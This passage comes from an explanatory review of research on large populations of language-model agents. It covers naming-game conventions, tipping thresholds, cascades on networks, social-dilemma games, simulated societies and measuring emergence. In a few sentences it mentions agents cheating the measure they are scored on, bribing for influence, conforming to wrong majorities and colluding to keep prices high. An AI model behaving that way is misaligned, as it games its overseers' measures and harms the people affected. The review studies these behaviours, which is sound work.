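$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,\,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k.$$

The sum represents agents whose memory becomes k, and the last term represents agents whose memory changes from k at their next meeting. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j at a rate proportional to $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that the first agent has memory k after the meeting.

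For some pairs, the calculation showed that agreement was stable on only one of the two words. For others, agreement on either word was stable, but a population of agents that started with empty memories would end up agreeing on the favoured word. The equation also accounted for some failures to agree. It showed that agreement on either "less" or "more" would break down in large Llama populations, which never settled on either word.

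These results seem to conflict with those of De Marzo and colleagues, where agreement became harder as populations grew. But their agents had to read a list as long as the population, whereas agents in the naming game remember five meetings, whatever the population size. De Marzo and colleagues also cancelled out the small preferences that Flint and colleagues wanted to study. Finally, agreement in the naming game required only 98% of recent meetings to match, which is possible with about 1% of agents dissenting. A population of 1,000 with ten dissenters would therefore count as agreeing in the naming game, but not under the definition De Marzo and colleagues used.

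### How many committed agents it takes to change a convention

A population that has settled on one word can still switch to another if some agents always choose the new word, whatever their partners do. The critical mass is the share of these committed agents needed to cause the switch. Estimates from theoretical models had ranged from 10% to 40%, and a laboratory experiment with people had found about 25%.

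Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found no single critical mass for language models. They used four fairly small open models and measured the critical mass for every pair in several sets of labels, including eight names for emotions. In populations running a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could replace one emotion word with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63%. For another pair, the two thresholds were closer, at 21% and 29%. In one case the population abandoned the established word without any committed agents, and no committed group was large enough to bring it back.

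The critical mass for the same pair of words also differed between models. In some Llama populations, agreement on either word was so unstable that a tiny committed group could break it, but no group could establish the other word. A convention that is stable with one model might therefore be fragile after the developer switches to another.

In small populations, the critical mass could vary substantially from run to run, because a few chance meetings can change most agents' memories. As populations grew, the critical mass rose or fell, depending on the model and the words, and settled at a stable value once the population was fairly large. A critical mass measured with 20 agents could therefore be too high or too low for 2,000, and finding out which would require further tests or a calculation.

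Flint and colleagues also found that a convention can be hard to displace with one rival and easy to displace with another, and that making a third word available can change the critical mass. Surviving a test against one rival is therefore weak evidence that a convention is secure. It would be safer to test several likely alternatives, and to repeat the tests when the model or the list of options changes.

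### What researchers calculated in advance

De Marzo and colleagues fitted β to the choices of individual agents, so the equation predicted whether a population would agree without being fitted to population outcomes. Simulations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o supported the prediction, since the time to agreement rose steeply near the calculated limits. But the equation can't be used to work out how β changes with population size. A forecast for 1,000 agents therefore requires showing one agent lists of 999 choices and measuring β again. This takes far less computation than simulating the whole population, but it isn't an extrapolation from small groups. The researchers also changed the rule for the critical size between versions, so the published limits were not forecasts fixed in advance.

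In the naming game, an older theory predicts the population's choice by assuming that each agent has a fixed preference. It could account for amplified preferences but not for created or reversed ones. Even for Phi, the model it suited best, it was badly wrong for five of the eleven word pairs. Flint and colleagues successfully calculated the population's choice by measuring how an agent responds to every possible memory, not just its first choice.

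The researchers developed their mean-field equation after seeing large populations become so consistent, to explain why it happened. They took the equation's probabilities from measurements of one agent rather than fitting them to the population results. Because the large simulations use the same probabilities, their agreement with the equation confirms that averaging works, but not that 10,000 agents calling a real model would behave the same way. The evidence for that comes from comparisons with real models, which the researchers could run only in smaller populations. The stable critical masses in the tipping study depend on the same kind of calculation.

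Itkin wrote down numerical predictions for his measurements, but saved them to his public repository together with the results. As he acknowledges, the repository's history can't show which came first.

### From choosing a label to doing a job

De Marzo told ScienceAlert that following the majority is only one part of cooperation, and that his study is not evidence of agents collaborating on anything complicated. The agents in these experiments only had to agree. Members of a working team usually need to do different things, and a strong tendency to follow the majority could hinder that, as copying may have done in the single team of 100.

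Some decisions within a project resemble the experiments. Programmers need to agree on a file format or the name of a function, and it may hardly matter which they choose as long as everyone uses it. But the options in real projects are rarely equally good. ScienceAlert gives the example of agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code.

Later studies suggest that agents also follow majorities that are wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to say which of two lines matched a third. The models were always right when they answered alone, but began to choose the wrong line after reading that a group of others had chosen it. They conformed more when the prompt described the others as scientists or judges than when it described them as children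 or chatbots.

The conformity simulations by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. Dolan reports that a chance early majority could keep populations of 50 agents for long periods in positions their members individually disfavoured. Stubborn agents could also push a population into such a position, and it could stay there even after the researchers removed them. Neither study had been peer reviewed when Dolan described them.

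All these populations consisted of copies of one model, and in the two main designs an agent could see or meet any of the others. In many real groups, agents see only some of the rest. The same method would also be hard to apply to richer tasks. With five remembered meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories to measure if agents choose between two words, and about ten billion if they choose among ten. If agents write free text, nobody can list the possibilities.

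Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Neutral agents still produced a bias that grew with the population, but the higher cost limited the population sizes the researchers could test. Forecasting a software team in the same way would require sorting its members' possible memories into a manageable number of types, with memories of the same type leading to similar actions. Experiments with two words can't show what those types are.

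## Experiments with networks and conflicting interests

In the label experiments, any agent could see or meet any other, so they all faced much the same situation. On a social network, one agent may follow three accounts and another a hundred, and each sees only what those accounts do, so one response function may not describe both agents. The agents in the label experiments also had no reason to work against one another, since both agents in a pair gained whenever their labels matched. Researchers have now tested agents on networks and agents with conflicting interests, though mostly in separate experiments.

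In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) let 1,000 networked agents decide whether to share a political post and recorded how far it spread from contact to contact, a process known as an information cascade. They then tried to predict the spread from measurements of a single agent.

### A post spreading through 1,000 agents

All the agents ran mistral:7b, a small open model, and were instructed to act as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. At the start, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents, the seeds, had already shared the post. If a remaining agent had at least one contact that had shared the post, the software told it how many of its contacts supported the post and asked whether to reshare it, yes or no. An agent that declined was asked again each time another of its contacts shared the post. Agents couldn't take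 back a share, and the cascade ended when a round produced no new shares.

Two of the three kinds of network had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third had hubs. Its best-connected agent had 155 contacts, while 71% of its agents had only three to five. The four posts were one-sentence statements in favour of limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police, and the right to own a gun. Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades for each combination of post, network and seed share that they tested.

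To predict the results, they measured a response function with two inputs:

$$f(m,k) = P(\text{share} \mid m \text{ of } k \text{ contacts have shared}).$$

They gave one agent the same prompt that the agents in the network received, 200 times for each pair of m and k, and counted how often it answered yes. They needed about two million queries per post to cover the numbers of contacts that occurred in the networks.

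Both the number and the fraction of an agent's contacts that had shared a post affected whether the agent shared it. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share did so itself at most 1% of the time, whereas one that saw 20 of 100 share, the same fraction, did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. But the number required also rose with the number of contacts. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven of them had, while with 152 contacts it took 12 to 18.

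The choice of post mattered most when an agent had few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun post, the agent shared it 82% of the time. For the other posts, the figure was at most 23%.

### From one agent's answers to the size of a cascade

An agent may get several chances to share, so its answer to a single question isn't enough. The probability that it has shared by the time m of its contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

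$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr).$$

Suppose an agent agrees to share 20% of the time when one contact has shared and 50% of the time when two have. The chance that it has shared after the second request is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

The next step is a mean-field prediction that keeps track of how many contacts each agent has. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared, and $\rho_0$ the share of seeds. Then

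$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\sum_k w_k\,A(k,q).$$

The first term is the probability that the agent at the end of the link is a seed. If it is not a seed, it has k contacts with probability $w_k$, and $A(k,q)$ is the probability that it has shared because of its other k − 1 contacts, each of which has shared with probability q. $A(k,q)$ is an average of F over the possible numbers of sharing contacts. Setting q = 0 on the right-hand side gives q = $\rho_0$. Putting that value back in gives a larger one, and repeating this until q stops growing follows the cascade to its end. A similar average then gives the fraction of all agents that have shared.

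The calculation predicts a tipping point, which is the share of seeds at which a cascade first reaches half of the agents. The table shows the calculated values.

| Post | Random, 2 contacts on average | Random, 5 contacts on average | With hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | Over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
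| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

In the simulations with real model calls, the tipping points ranged across posts from 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser random network and from 5.6% to 14.7% on the network with hubs. The calculated ranges were close, especially for the random network, at 5.8% to 21.1% and 4.4% to 13.3%. The calculation also reproduced the oddest result, that only the gun post spread suddenly from a small seed on the sparsest network. This happened because one sharing contact was usually enough to persuade an agent with few contacts. The calculated tipping point there was 1.6% and the simulated one was about 3%, though the smallest seed share tested with real model calls was 2%.

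### What happens without the number of contacts

Baumann and Starnini repeated the calculation with a response function that depended only on the fraction of sharing contacts, averaged over the numbers of contacts in the network. On the network with hubs, this function predicted that a seed of 1% or less would be enough for every post, but the full measurement gave 4% to 13%. The average counted each number of contacts equally, so agents with ten or more contacts made up 94% of it but only 11% of the population. These agents need a smaller fraction of their contacts to share before they share too, so the average wrongly treated everyone else as equally easy to persuade. Weighting the average by how common each number of contacts was, or by how often a cascade would reach agents with that number, reduced the typical error but didn't remove it.

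The error doesn't always go in the same direction. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the averaged response gave a 45% chance of sharing when one of three contacts had shared, but the measured chance was 82%. The averaged response therefore failed to predict a cascade that did happen. Baumann and Starnini show mathematically that no correction factor based on the network alone can fix such errors, because the errors depend on which part of the response function the cascade passes through.

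Measuring one agent in a large group, as De Marzo and colleagues did, works no better here. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response measured for an agent with 155 contacts. When that response depended on the fraction of contacts sharing a post, every post took over every network from a seed of 0.5%. The posts hardly spread at all when it depended on the number of contacts sharing, because it takes about a dozen to get an agent with 155 contacts to share, and an agent with four contacts can never see that many.

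The success of the full calculation is not very surprising. The agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so f(m,k) describes them completely, and simulated agents that draw their answers from it should behave like the real ones. The more useful finding is that the prediction fails badly when it leaves out one thing the agents can see. Unexpectedly, the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted, and on both random networks its cascades were closer to the averaged prediction than to the full one.

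The study covers one small model, one prompt and four posts. Each agent made one irreversible yes-or-no choice. The networks were artificial, and an agent's contacts were rarely linked to one another. The theory is less accurate when they are. The number of queries is another limit, since it grows with the square of the largest number of contacts any agent has. It's not yet clear whether researchers could safely measure only some values and interpolate the rest.

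### Conventions on a network

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed the naming game on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They reused the tables in which Flint and colleagues had recorded how four models responded to every possible memory. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair where agreement was certain, the same word won on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any agent could meet any other, large populations always settled on "she" over "he", but when each agent had only four fixed partners, 95% of populations of 10,000 settled on "he".

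The network mattered more for overturning a convention. On the network with the largest hubs, the median critical mass was 16% when Passaro and colleagues placed the committed agents at random, 35% when they placed them at the least-connected positions, and 3% when they placed them at the hubs. A test in which every agent can meet every other agent can't reveal this weakness, because all the agents are equally connected.

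Baumann and Starnini point out that this method assumes an agent responds the same way wherever it is in the network. The assumption seems safe in the naming game, where an agent meets one partner at a time and doesn't know how many partners it has. It would be much less safe if each agent could see a count of its contacts' choices.

### Three games with conflicting interests

In a social dilemma, each participant does best by acting selfishly, but everyone does badly if they all do. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three such games, each lasting 20 rounds. In each round, every player either cooperates or defects, then learns how many others cooperated but not which ones. The players can't communicate.

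In the public-goods game, each player starts a round with one unit and either keeps it or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all n players. If c players contribute, every player receives 2c/n, and those who kept their unit still have it. Everyone ends up with 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of four, a player gets back only half a unit from its own contribution, so it always earns more by keeping its unit.

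In the collective-risk game, each player can again keep one unit or give it up, this time to prevent a disaster. If at least half of the players give, everyone receives 2, and otherwise they receive nothing. The total is highest when exactly half give, because further contributions are wasted, and lowest when the group is one contribution short.

In the common-resource game, players harvest a shared stock such as a forest. With n players and a stock of S, a restrained player takes S/2n and a greedy one takes twice as much. If everyone is restrained, they take half of a full stock and it grows back completely. If everyone is greedy in the first round, they take the whole stock and it never grows back. With four players and a stock of 16, each player earns 2 per round, or 40 over the game, if everyone is restrained, but only 4 in total if everyone is greedy.

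Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe strategies for these games in ordinary language and then turn them into programs, which made the moves. Running large groups therefore took little computation, and the method would also let a developer inspect a strategy before using it. For each game, each model wrote 512 "collective" strategies, in response to words such as "altruistic", and 512 "selfish" ones.

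### Strategies that stop working in larger groups

Willis and colleagues first ran each model's strategies against one another in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare on a scale from 0%, the lowest total payoff the game allows, to 100%, the highest.

The clearest evidence that small tests can mislead came from Gemini in the common-resource game. In groups of four, Gemini was the most robust of the three models, and its strategies did well in every mixture of collective and selfish players. In groups of 64, its strategies reached only about 50% even when every player was collective, while collective strategies from Claude and GPT did well at every size. A developer who tested only groups of four would have picked Gemini, the only model whose collective strategies failed in large groups.

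Willis and colleagues then added imitation. They imagined 512 users, each of whom chooses a model and tells it to be collective or selfish. The users' agents play four games in randomly formed groups, and each user then compares results with another user chosen at random. User i copies user j's model and attitude with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_j - \pi_i)}},$$

where $\pi$ is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal payoffs, the chance of copying is 50%. If the other user did better by 0.5, it rises to 62%, so success has only a mild influence on any single choice. A user who switches gets a new strategy from the matching set, and occasionally a user changes model or attitude at random. The process ran for 2,000 generations.

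The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% for the collective-risk game is lower than the 24% that a group of 64 would score under the game's rules if nobody ever contributed.

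Willis and colleagues suggest that chance helps cooperation survive in small groups. If half of the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will consist only of collective users. Such groups can earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 will almost never be entirely collective, so selfish users nearly always have someone to exploit.

The games themselves also give each agent more reason to be selfish as groups grow. In the public-goods game, a contributor gets back 50% of the unit it contributes in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. In the common-resource game, one greedy player among three restrained ones reduces a full stock by about 16% for the next round, but one among 63 reduces it by less than 1%. An agent could therefore reason the same way in both groups and still act more selfishly in the larger one, so the results don't show that models reason worse in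 large groups. The results would probably look different if the personal return on contributing had stayed the same.

The general pattern held when each user played 16 games per generation, and when imitation depended more strongly or less strongly on success. The word "selfish" can mislead, however. With stronger imitation in groups of four, 87% of users in the common-resource game ended up with selfish Gemini strategies, yet welfare rose to 94%.

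Willis and colleagues present the imitation results as a guide to risks rather than a forecast. Real users may stay with a familiar product, and real agents might negotiate or build up reputations. The researchers also used small, cheap models and had them do little reasoning.

### When a small test carries over

Baumann and Starnini predicted the behaviour of 1,000 agents from measurements of one, while Willis and colleagues found that groups of four could be misleading about groups of 64. These results don't conflict. The total number of agents hardly matters in the cascade calculation. If a network grew from 1,000 agents to 10,000 but each still had about five contacts, every agent would face situations that the measurements already cover. Going from 4 players to 64, however, changes every player's situation, because each has less influence on the outcome and sees counts that never occur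 in a small group.

Willis and colleagues could still work out what groups of 64 would do, because they had the strategies as programs and could run them at any group size without querying a model again. The assumption that a result from a small group would carry over to a larger one failed. It is probably safer to identify the situations an agent will meet in the large group and test it in those, even if the test involves only one agent.

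This is much easier when agents see only a few numbers than when they read messages, remember earlier events or interact with agents that run other models. Researchers have tested each of these features, mostly on a small scale.

### Memory, persuasion and mixed models

Passaro and colleagues' agents remembered their last five meetings, but the researchers didn't vary this number. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied it in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*. They gave agents a memory of 2, 5 or 10 meetings and had them play the naming game with ten letters on eight networks of 16 agents. With a longer memory, agents settled more slowly on networks with short paths between all members, but faster on more centralised networks with tight clusters. The faster groups split into several camps that used different letters, rather than reaching agreement. The effect of memory therefore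 depends on the network, so measuring the two separately could be misleading. All the agents ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studies persuasion in networks of 32 agents that discussed mathematics questions or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona or expertise, and sent its friendly and unfriendly contacts a short message with its position and one reason. The paper models an agent's next opinion as a combination of its own leaning and the pull of its contacts. It estimates the strength of each influence from conversations in other groups, so unlike the cascade study, it doesn't predict a group's behaviour from one agent measured alone.

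On new questions, the model predicted the next round with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a scale where predicting no change scores 50%. Given only the opinions at the start, it scored 61% to 77% over the whole discussion, a fairly modest improvement on the 53% to 65% scored by assuming that nobody would change their mind. Groups with the same members, question and network often ended differently when El and colleagues ran them again, which limits how accurate any forecast of a single group could be. The model was better at predicting what share of groups would reach a clear majority, stay split or change sides, with average errors of about three to five percentage points.

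El and colleagues also tested a group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half running DeepSeek V4 Flash. Accuracy was about the same, at 80% to 82% for the next round and 67% to 70% over the whole discussion. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a realistic mixture, although each agent read only the latest round of messages.

Mixed groups of models may be hard to predict from tests of each model alone, as experiments with pairs show. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had two agents classify the same text and, when they disagreed, showed one of them the other's answer and explanation. Some models that had seemed certain changed their answers very easily. In a test of detecting sarcasm, Gemma 27B gave the same answer ten times out of ten for 99.95% of the texts, but it was the most easily persuaded model on that test.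 Whether an agent changed its answer generally depended more on its own model than on the other agent's. But GPT-OSS-20B was harder to persuade when the other agent ran a different model, and Llama 70B was easier to persuade, so testing each only with copies of itself would have given the wrong rates for mixed pairs.

In all of these experiments, each agent's goal stays fixed while its group is working. The imitation study comes closest to an exception, but its users change their instructions between games, and the agents then start again with a new strategy. If a user changed an agent's task halfway through, or the agent adopted a goal from another agent's message, it could respond differently to the same information, in which case a response function measured at the start would no longer apply.

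Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such features to the measurements one at a time until the calculated and simulated behaviour agree again. As with memories in the naming game, the number of situations to measure would grow quickly. If an agent had five contacts running one model and five running another, and responded differently to each model, it could face 36 combinations of sharers instead of 11.

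## Simulated societies and the measurement of emergence

Researchers can measure an agent's responses in advance only if they can list what it will see, which nobody can do for a simulated society. The agents move around a map, gather materials, trade, build things, talk and remember what happened to them, often with no right answer to reach. A population choosing between k and z has only a few possible outcomes, whereas a society might end up with a market, a famine or a priesthood. Such simulations can therefore produce behaviour that no experimenter thought to look for, but researchers often decide what counts as a result after they have seen it.

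### From a thousand villagers to a million users

In *Project Sid* (2024), the start-up Altera placed groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft. It claimed that the agents developed specialised roles by themselves, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion. Altera called this progress towards "AI civilizations". According to Üren (2025), in *Bin yapay zeka kendi köyünü kurdu*, some agents acted as leaders or priests, and others paid bribes to gain influence. Other groups got stuck in endless exchanges of politeness or kept chasing goals they couldn't reach. The developers had to add mechanisms to break these loops, so the society's stability came partly from their intervention.

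Simulations of social media used more agents. OASIS, a simulator published in November 2024, had up to a million, and its developers reported that it reproduced patterns known from X and Reddit, such as herd behaviour. But each user of a social network reads only a few of its posts, so simulating a million users does not show how many agents can work on one project.

### SwarmWorld and the objects agents leave behind

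SwarmWorld, a 2026 simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT, includes a set of comparisons, which Project Sid's headline claims lacked. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, the researchers put 200 agents on a grid of 72 by 54 squares with scattered deposits of materials such as chitin, cellulose and algae. Droughts, storms and pollution struck periodically. The agents' one long-term task was to build devices and write control programs that would make the environment more resilient. They all started out equal, with no assigned roles.

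The researchers ran four versions, which removed more and more of what connects the members of a society.

| Condition | Messages, notes, teaching and trade | Copying others' programs | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| No communication | No | Yes | Shared |
| No explicit culture | No | No | Shared |
| Independent search | No | No | 100 agents, each in its own world |

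In the version without explicit culture, agents could still notice that a deposit had shrunk or a new machine had appeared. Comparing each row with the next isolates the effect of one factor, which is conversation in the first comparison, inheritance of programs in the second, and the shared world in the third.

Stigmergy is biologists' term for coordination through traces left in the environment. An ant leaves a scent on the ground, for example, and other ants follow it without any direct signal between them. Machines in SwarmWorld served as similar traces because they stayed where agents had built them and kept running. In one case, an agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) reports that most reuse began this way,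 with an agent observing an existing object rather than receiving a message.

For the main test, the researchers removed all the agents, exposed the village to further disasters and scored how well the machines kept working throughout. The simulated physics determined the score, which is more reliable than asking the agents or another model whether the village had succeeded. The shared world without explicit culture averaged 0.0446, about 25% more than the 0.0356 for independent search, even though the independent search score used the best of the 100 lone agents on each measure.

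Agents in that shared world could neither talk nor copy programs, so the advantage can't have come from either. It may have come from their ability to avoid a depleted area or build where no machine stood yet. Part of the 25% may also come from having many builders' machines in one place. Soha reports that both sides had equal opportunities to make decisions, but the lone agents' were spread over 100 worlds, so each of their villages had a single builder. The researchers could check this explanation by moving the machines of many lone agents into one world and running the same storms against them.

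The advantage also depended on the goal. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the paper as claiming only "a bounded form of swarm advantage", which is greatest when agents have to build and maintain a collection of technologies. Independent search remained competitive when the aim was to find the single best device. This fits the small-team experiments, in which picking the best of many separate attempts was often hard to beat.

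In TerraLingua, another simulated world, the written records that agents left for one another mattered only when other agents reused them, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The number of notes or machines in a society is therefore a poor measure of how well its members coordinate, and a record of which ones others picked up and changed is more informative.

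### Fifty agents in Minecraft

The Minecraft colony that took 11 minutes to appoint a fertilizer operator was part of a test by Y Combinator Labs and Olam Labs in autumn 2026. They published it as "Agents in Games", according to PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft*. All 50 agents ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They could explore, build, run programs, message one another and save plans in a shared space, according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, and the researchers appointed no leader.

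An agent called Ada came to lead the colony. Of the other 49 agents, 46 sent their first direct message to Ada, who went on to receive 616 messages, write the settlement plan and decide who did what. On the first night, zombies, skeletons and spiders caused 22 deaths. An agent that died lost only its equipment and could return at once, but after the third night Ada suspended digging and distant exploration and told the agents to wait in lit shelters for safe tasks. This protected them but left them short of food. The colony then organised fishing shifts, had an agent record who was hungry, and set up procedures for handing out rations.

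Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* points out that Ada's name came first in the directory of agents, which explains her rise more simply than the emergence of government does. Fifty copies of one model given the same list are likely to start at the top. If the researchers had shuffled the directory, a different agent might have led the colony, or each agent might have written to a different colleague and no leader would have appeared.

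Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry colleague, but another agent picked it up and ate it, and the colony then banned throwing food. The English word for throwing appeared in 7 messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings. A single run can't separate the two possible causes of this increase. It looks like a rule spreading through a group, but food was also getting scarcer, which would have produced more messages about handing it over anyway.

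The test is weak evidence mainly because the researchers ran it only once, with one model and one group size. Nobody knows whether a second colony would have become so cautious, or whether five agents would have done the same. The account of the colony also consists largely of its most amusing moments. Tom's Hardware reports that the behaviour reminded the researchers of agents that write software. That is a reasonable hunch to follow up, but it isn't a finding. The researchers did repeat one later contest, a strategy game in which GPT agents beat Claude agents in six of seven matches. But if the two sides were equally good, one of them would still win at least six of seven matches by luck one time in eight. The software is public, so others can run the colony again with a shuffled directory or a different model.

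### Describing emergence and defining it

La Malfa and colleagues object to this style of research. They examined more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention emergent behaviour and found only a few that defined clear measures of it. Most described the behaviour in words and reported the most notable examples. They call Project Sid's results "primarily observational" because the developers let the system run for a long time and then picked out interesting behaviour, which a thousand agents will almost always produce if they run long enough.

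They also give an argument against their own view, which is that biologists studied flocks of birds and economists studied market crashes by watching them, and nobody denies that these are group phenomena. This is a fair defence of observation as a first step, but a weaker one of stopping there, because researchers can check a claim about real flocks on other flocks, while many simulated societies were run only once.

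La Malfa and colleagues want a definition of emergence that evidence could refute, and suggest tying it to the agents' goals. If agents are told to maximise productivity and one finds a way to cheat the measure, its behaviour still relates to the goal they were given. If the agents start to pursue an entirely different goal, that is a different kind of emergence. An observer would know before the run what to look for, though it would often be hard to tell which goal an agent is pursuing.

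They also ask whether the behaviours come from the interaction between agents or are what a capable language model tends to produce anyway. The prompt is one obvious source, since an agent instructed to build a thriving civilization is likely to produce something that resembles one. The scenario is another source. Minecraft's monsters come out at night, which makes shelters sensible, and its built-in villagers trade in emeralds, which Project Sid's agents also used as money.

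Human writing may be the largest source, and it is the hardest to remove. Language models have learned from many stories in which settlements have chiefs, priests and thieves. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) tried to remove nearly every other source. They gave groups of three agents a minimal prompt, no memory from one turn to the next, and a shared store of text that steadily decayed, so text lasted only if the agents kept rewriting it. Across repeated runs with different combinations of models, the agents divided up roles, invented protocols and made up myths.

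Jones and Hauert treat this as culture that nobody designed from above. The decaying store explains why the agents cooperated on keeping records, since anything they neglected disappeared. It doesn't explain the myths, and the prompt was minimal, so the myths most likely came from training. The experiment also weakens the case that Project Sid's religion was an effect of scale, because three agents were enough to produce myths. A useful comparison would be to have a single model write the story of an entire village. If that story contained the same priests and rules, finding them in a simulation would not be evidence that interaction produced them. They could still matter in practice, because agents that form a cartel raise prices even if they learned about cartels from their training data.

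### Synergy

Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures emergence using synergy, which is information that parts carry together but not individually. For example, suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end and is on when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is up or down at random, someone who sees only one switch still finds the lamp equally likely to be on or off, but someone who sees both knows which it is. Each switch alone carries 0 bits of information about the lamp, and the two together carry 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

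The opposite is redundancy. Two thermometers in the same room give nearly the same information about the temperature, so reading the second adds almost nothing. Information decomposition divides what two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ reveal about an outcome $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

$R$ is the redundant information that either source provides, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are what only the first and only the second provides, and $S$ is the synergy. For the lamp, $S$ is 1 bit and the rest are zero. Researchers can measure the total and what each source provides by itself ($R + U_1$ and $R + U_2$), but these are three measurements for four unknowns. They have to choose a definition of redundancy to solve for the rest, and different definitions can give different amounts of synergy from the same data.

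Synergy also doesn't require cooperation. Two people who flip the hallway switches at random, unaware of each other, still produce the full bit of synergy. A positive score therefore means little until researchers have ruled out less interesting explanations.

### The guessing game

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for wider use of this approach and describes how Riedl tested the measure on groups of ten agents that had to find a number together. Each agent made a guess, and the software told the agents only whether the group as a whole was too high or too low. They did not know the size of the group or each other's guesses.

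The game is difficult for agents that all think alike. Suppose ten guesses have to add up to 300 and currently add up to 350. If every agent lowers its guess by 10, the total falls to 250, and if every agent then raises it by 10, the total is back at 350. The group can go back and forth indefinitely. If five agents lower their guesses by 10 and five leave theirs alone, the group hits the target at once. The agents need to share a goal but respond to the feedback differently.

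Riedl randomly assigned groups of agents to three conditions. In the Plain condition, the control, agents received only the task. In the Persona condition, each agent also received its own character. In the ToM condition (for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think), agents also received an instruction to think about the other agents.

Plain groups showed strong synergy over time, meaning that the agents' combined guesses carried information about what came next that single guesses did not, but little coordinated alignment. Personas gave the agents stable differences, and with the added instruction the groups' behaviour also became more stable. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups succeeded, but their combination did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), so synergy was associated with success when the agents were also aligned with the common signal.

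The agents could not have copied one another, because they never saw one another's guesses, and random assignment makes it likely that the instructions caused the differences between conditions. The shared feedback is still a complication, because ten agents that are told "too high" will tend to move together even if none takes the others into account. A common check is to combine the records of agents from different games. This keeps each agent's habits but removes any influence between the agents, so any remaining synergy must come from the habits.

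*Claims of emergence* compares the ToM instruction to a dial that moves a group from chaos to stability. The comparison goes further than the experiment supports, because the instruction was either present or absent. Showing a transition would require varying something gradually, such as the share of agents that have the instruction. The result does complicate the question of whether group behaviour comes from the prompt or from interaction, because here it came from both. A short instruction changed how agents that couldn't see one another worked together.

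### From detecting emergence to predicting it

A positive result, with suitable controls, establishes that a group has structure that nobody could find by studying its members' records one at a time. This answers the complaint that emergence is only a matter of description. The result applies to a particular model, task and prompt, and it doesn't measure whether the structure is useful. Agents that coordinate to keep prices high could score just as well as agents that coordinate to repair software.

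Synergy also isn't a forecast, because researchers calculate it from the records of a group that has already run. The calculations for networks started from one agent's response function and worked out what the group would do. To predict success from synergy, researchers would have to measure it in the first few rounds, state which groups they expect to succeed, and check those predictions on groups they had not used to develop the prediction rule.

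Emergence is also harder to measure in large groups. If each agent can guess any of ten numbers, two agents have 100 possible combinations of guesses, but ten agents have ten billion, far more than any experiment could sample. Researchers can examine agents in pairs instead, but this can miss patterns that depend on more than two agents. For example, if a lamp is on whenever an odd number of its three switches are up, the positions of any two switches give no information about whether it is on.

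## Large groups of agents observed outside the laboratory

Nobody set up the largest groups of agents as experiments. In the planned cases, a company wanted the agents to produce a web browser or a mathematical proof. In the best-documented unplanned case, a company was testing agents separately and more than a thousand of them found one another. These groups had real tools and worked for days, unlike the laboratory populations that chose between two letters. It is fairly easy to see what they did, but hard to tell why, because nobody ran a second group for comparison.

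### Cursor's browser

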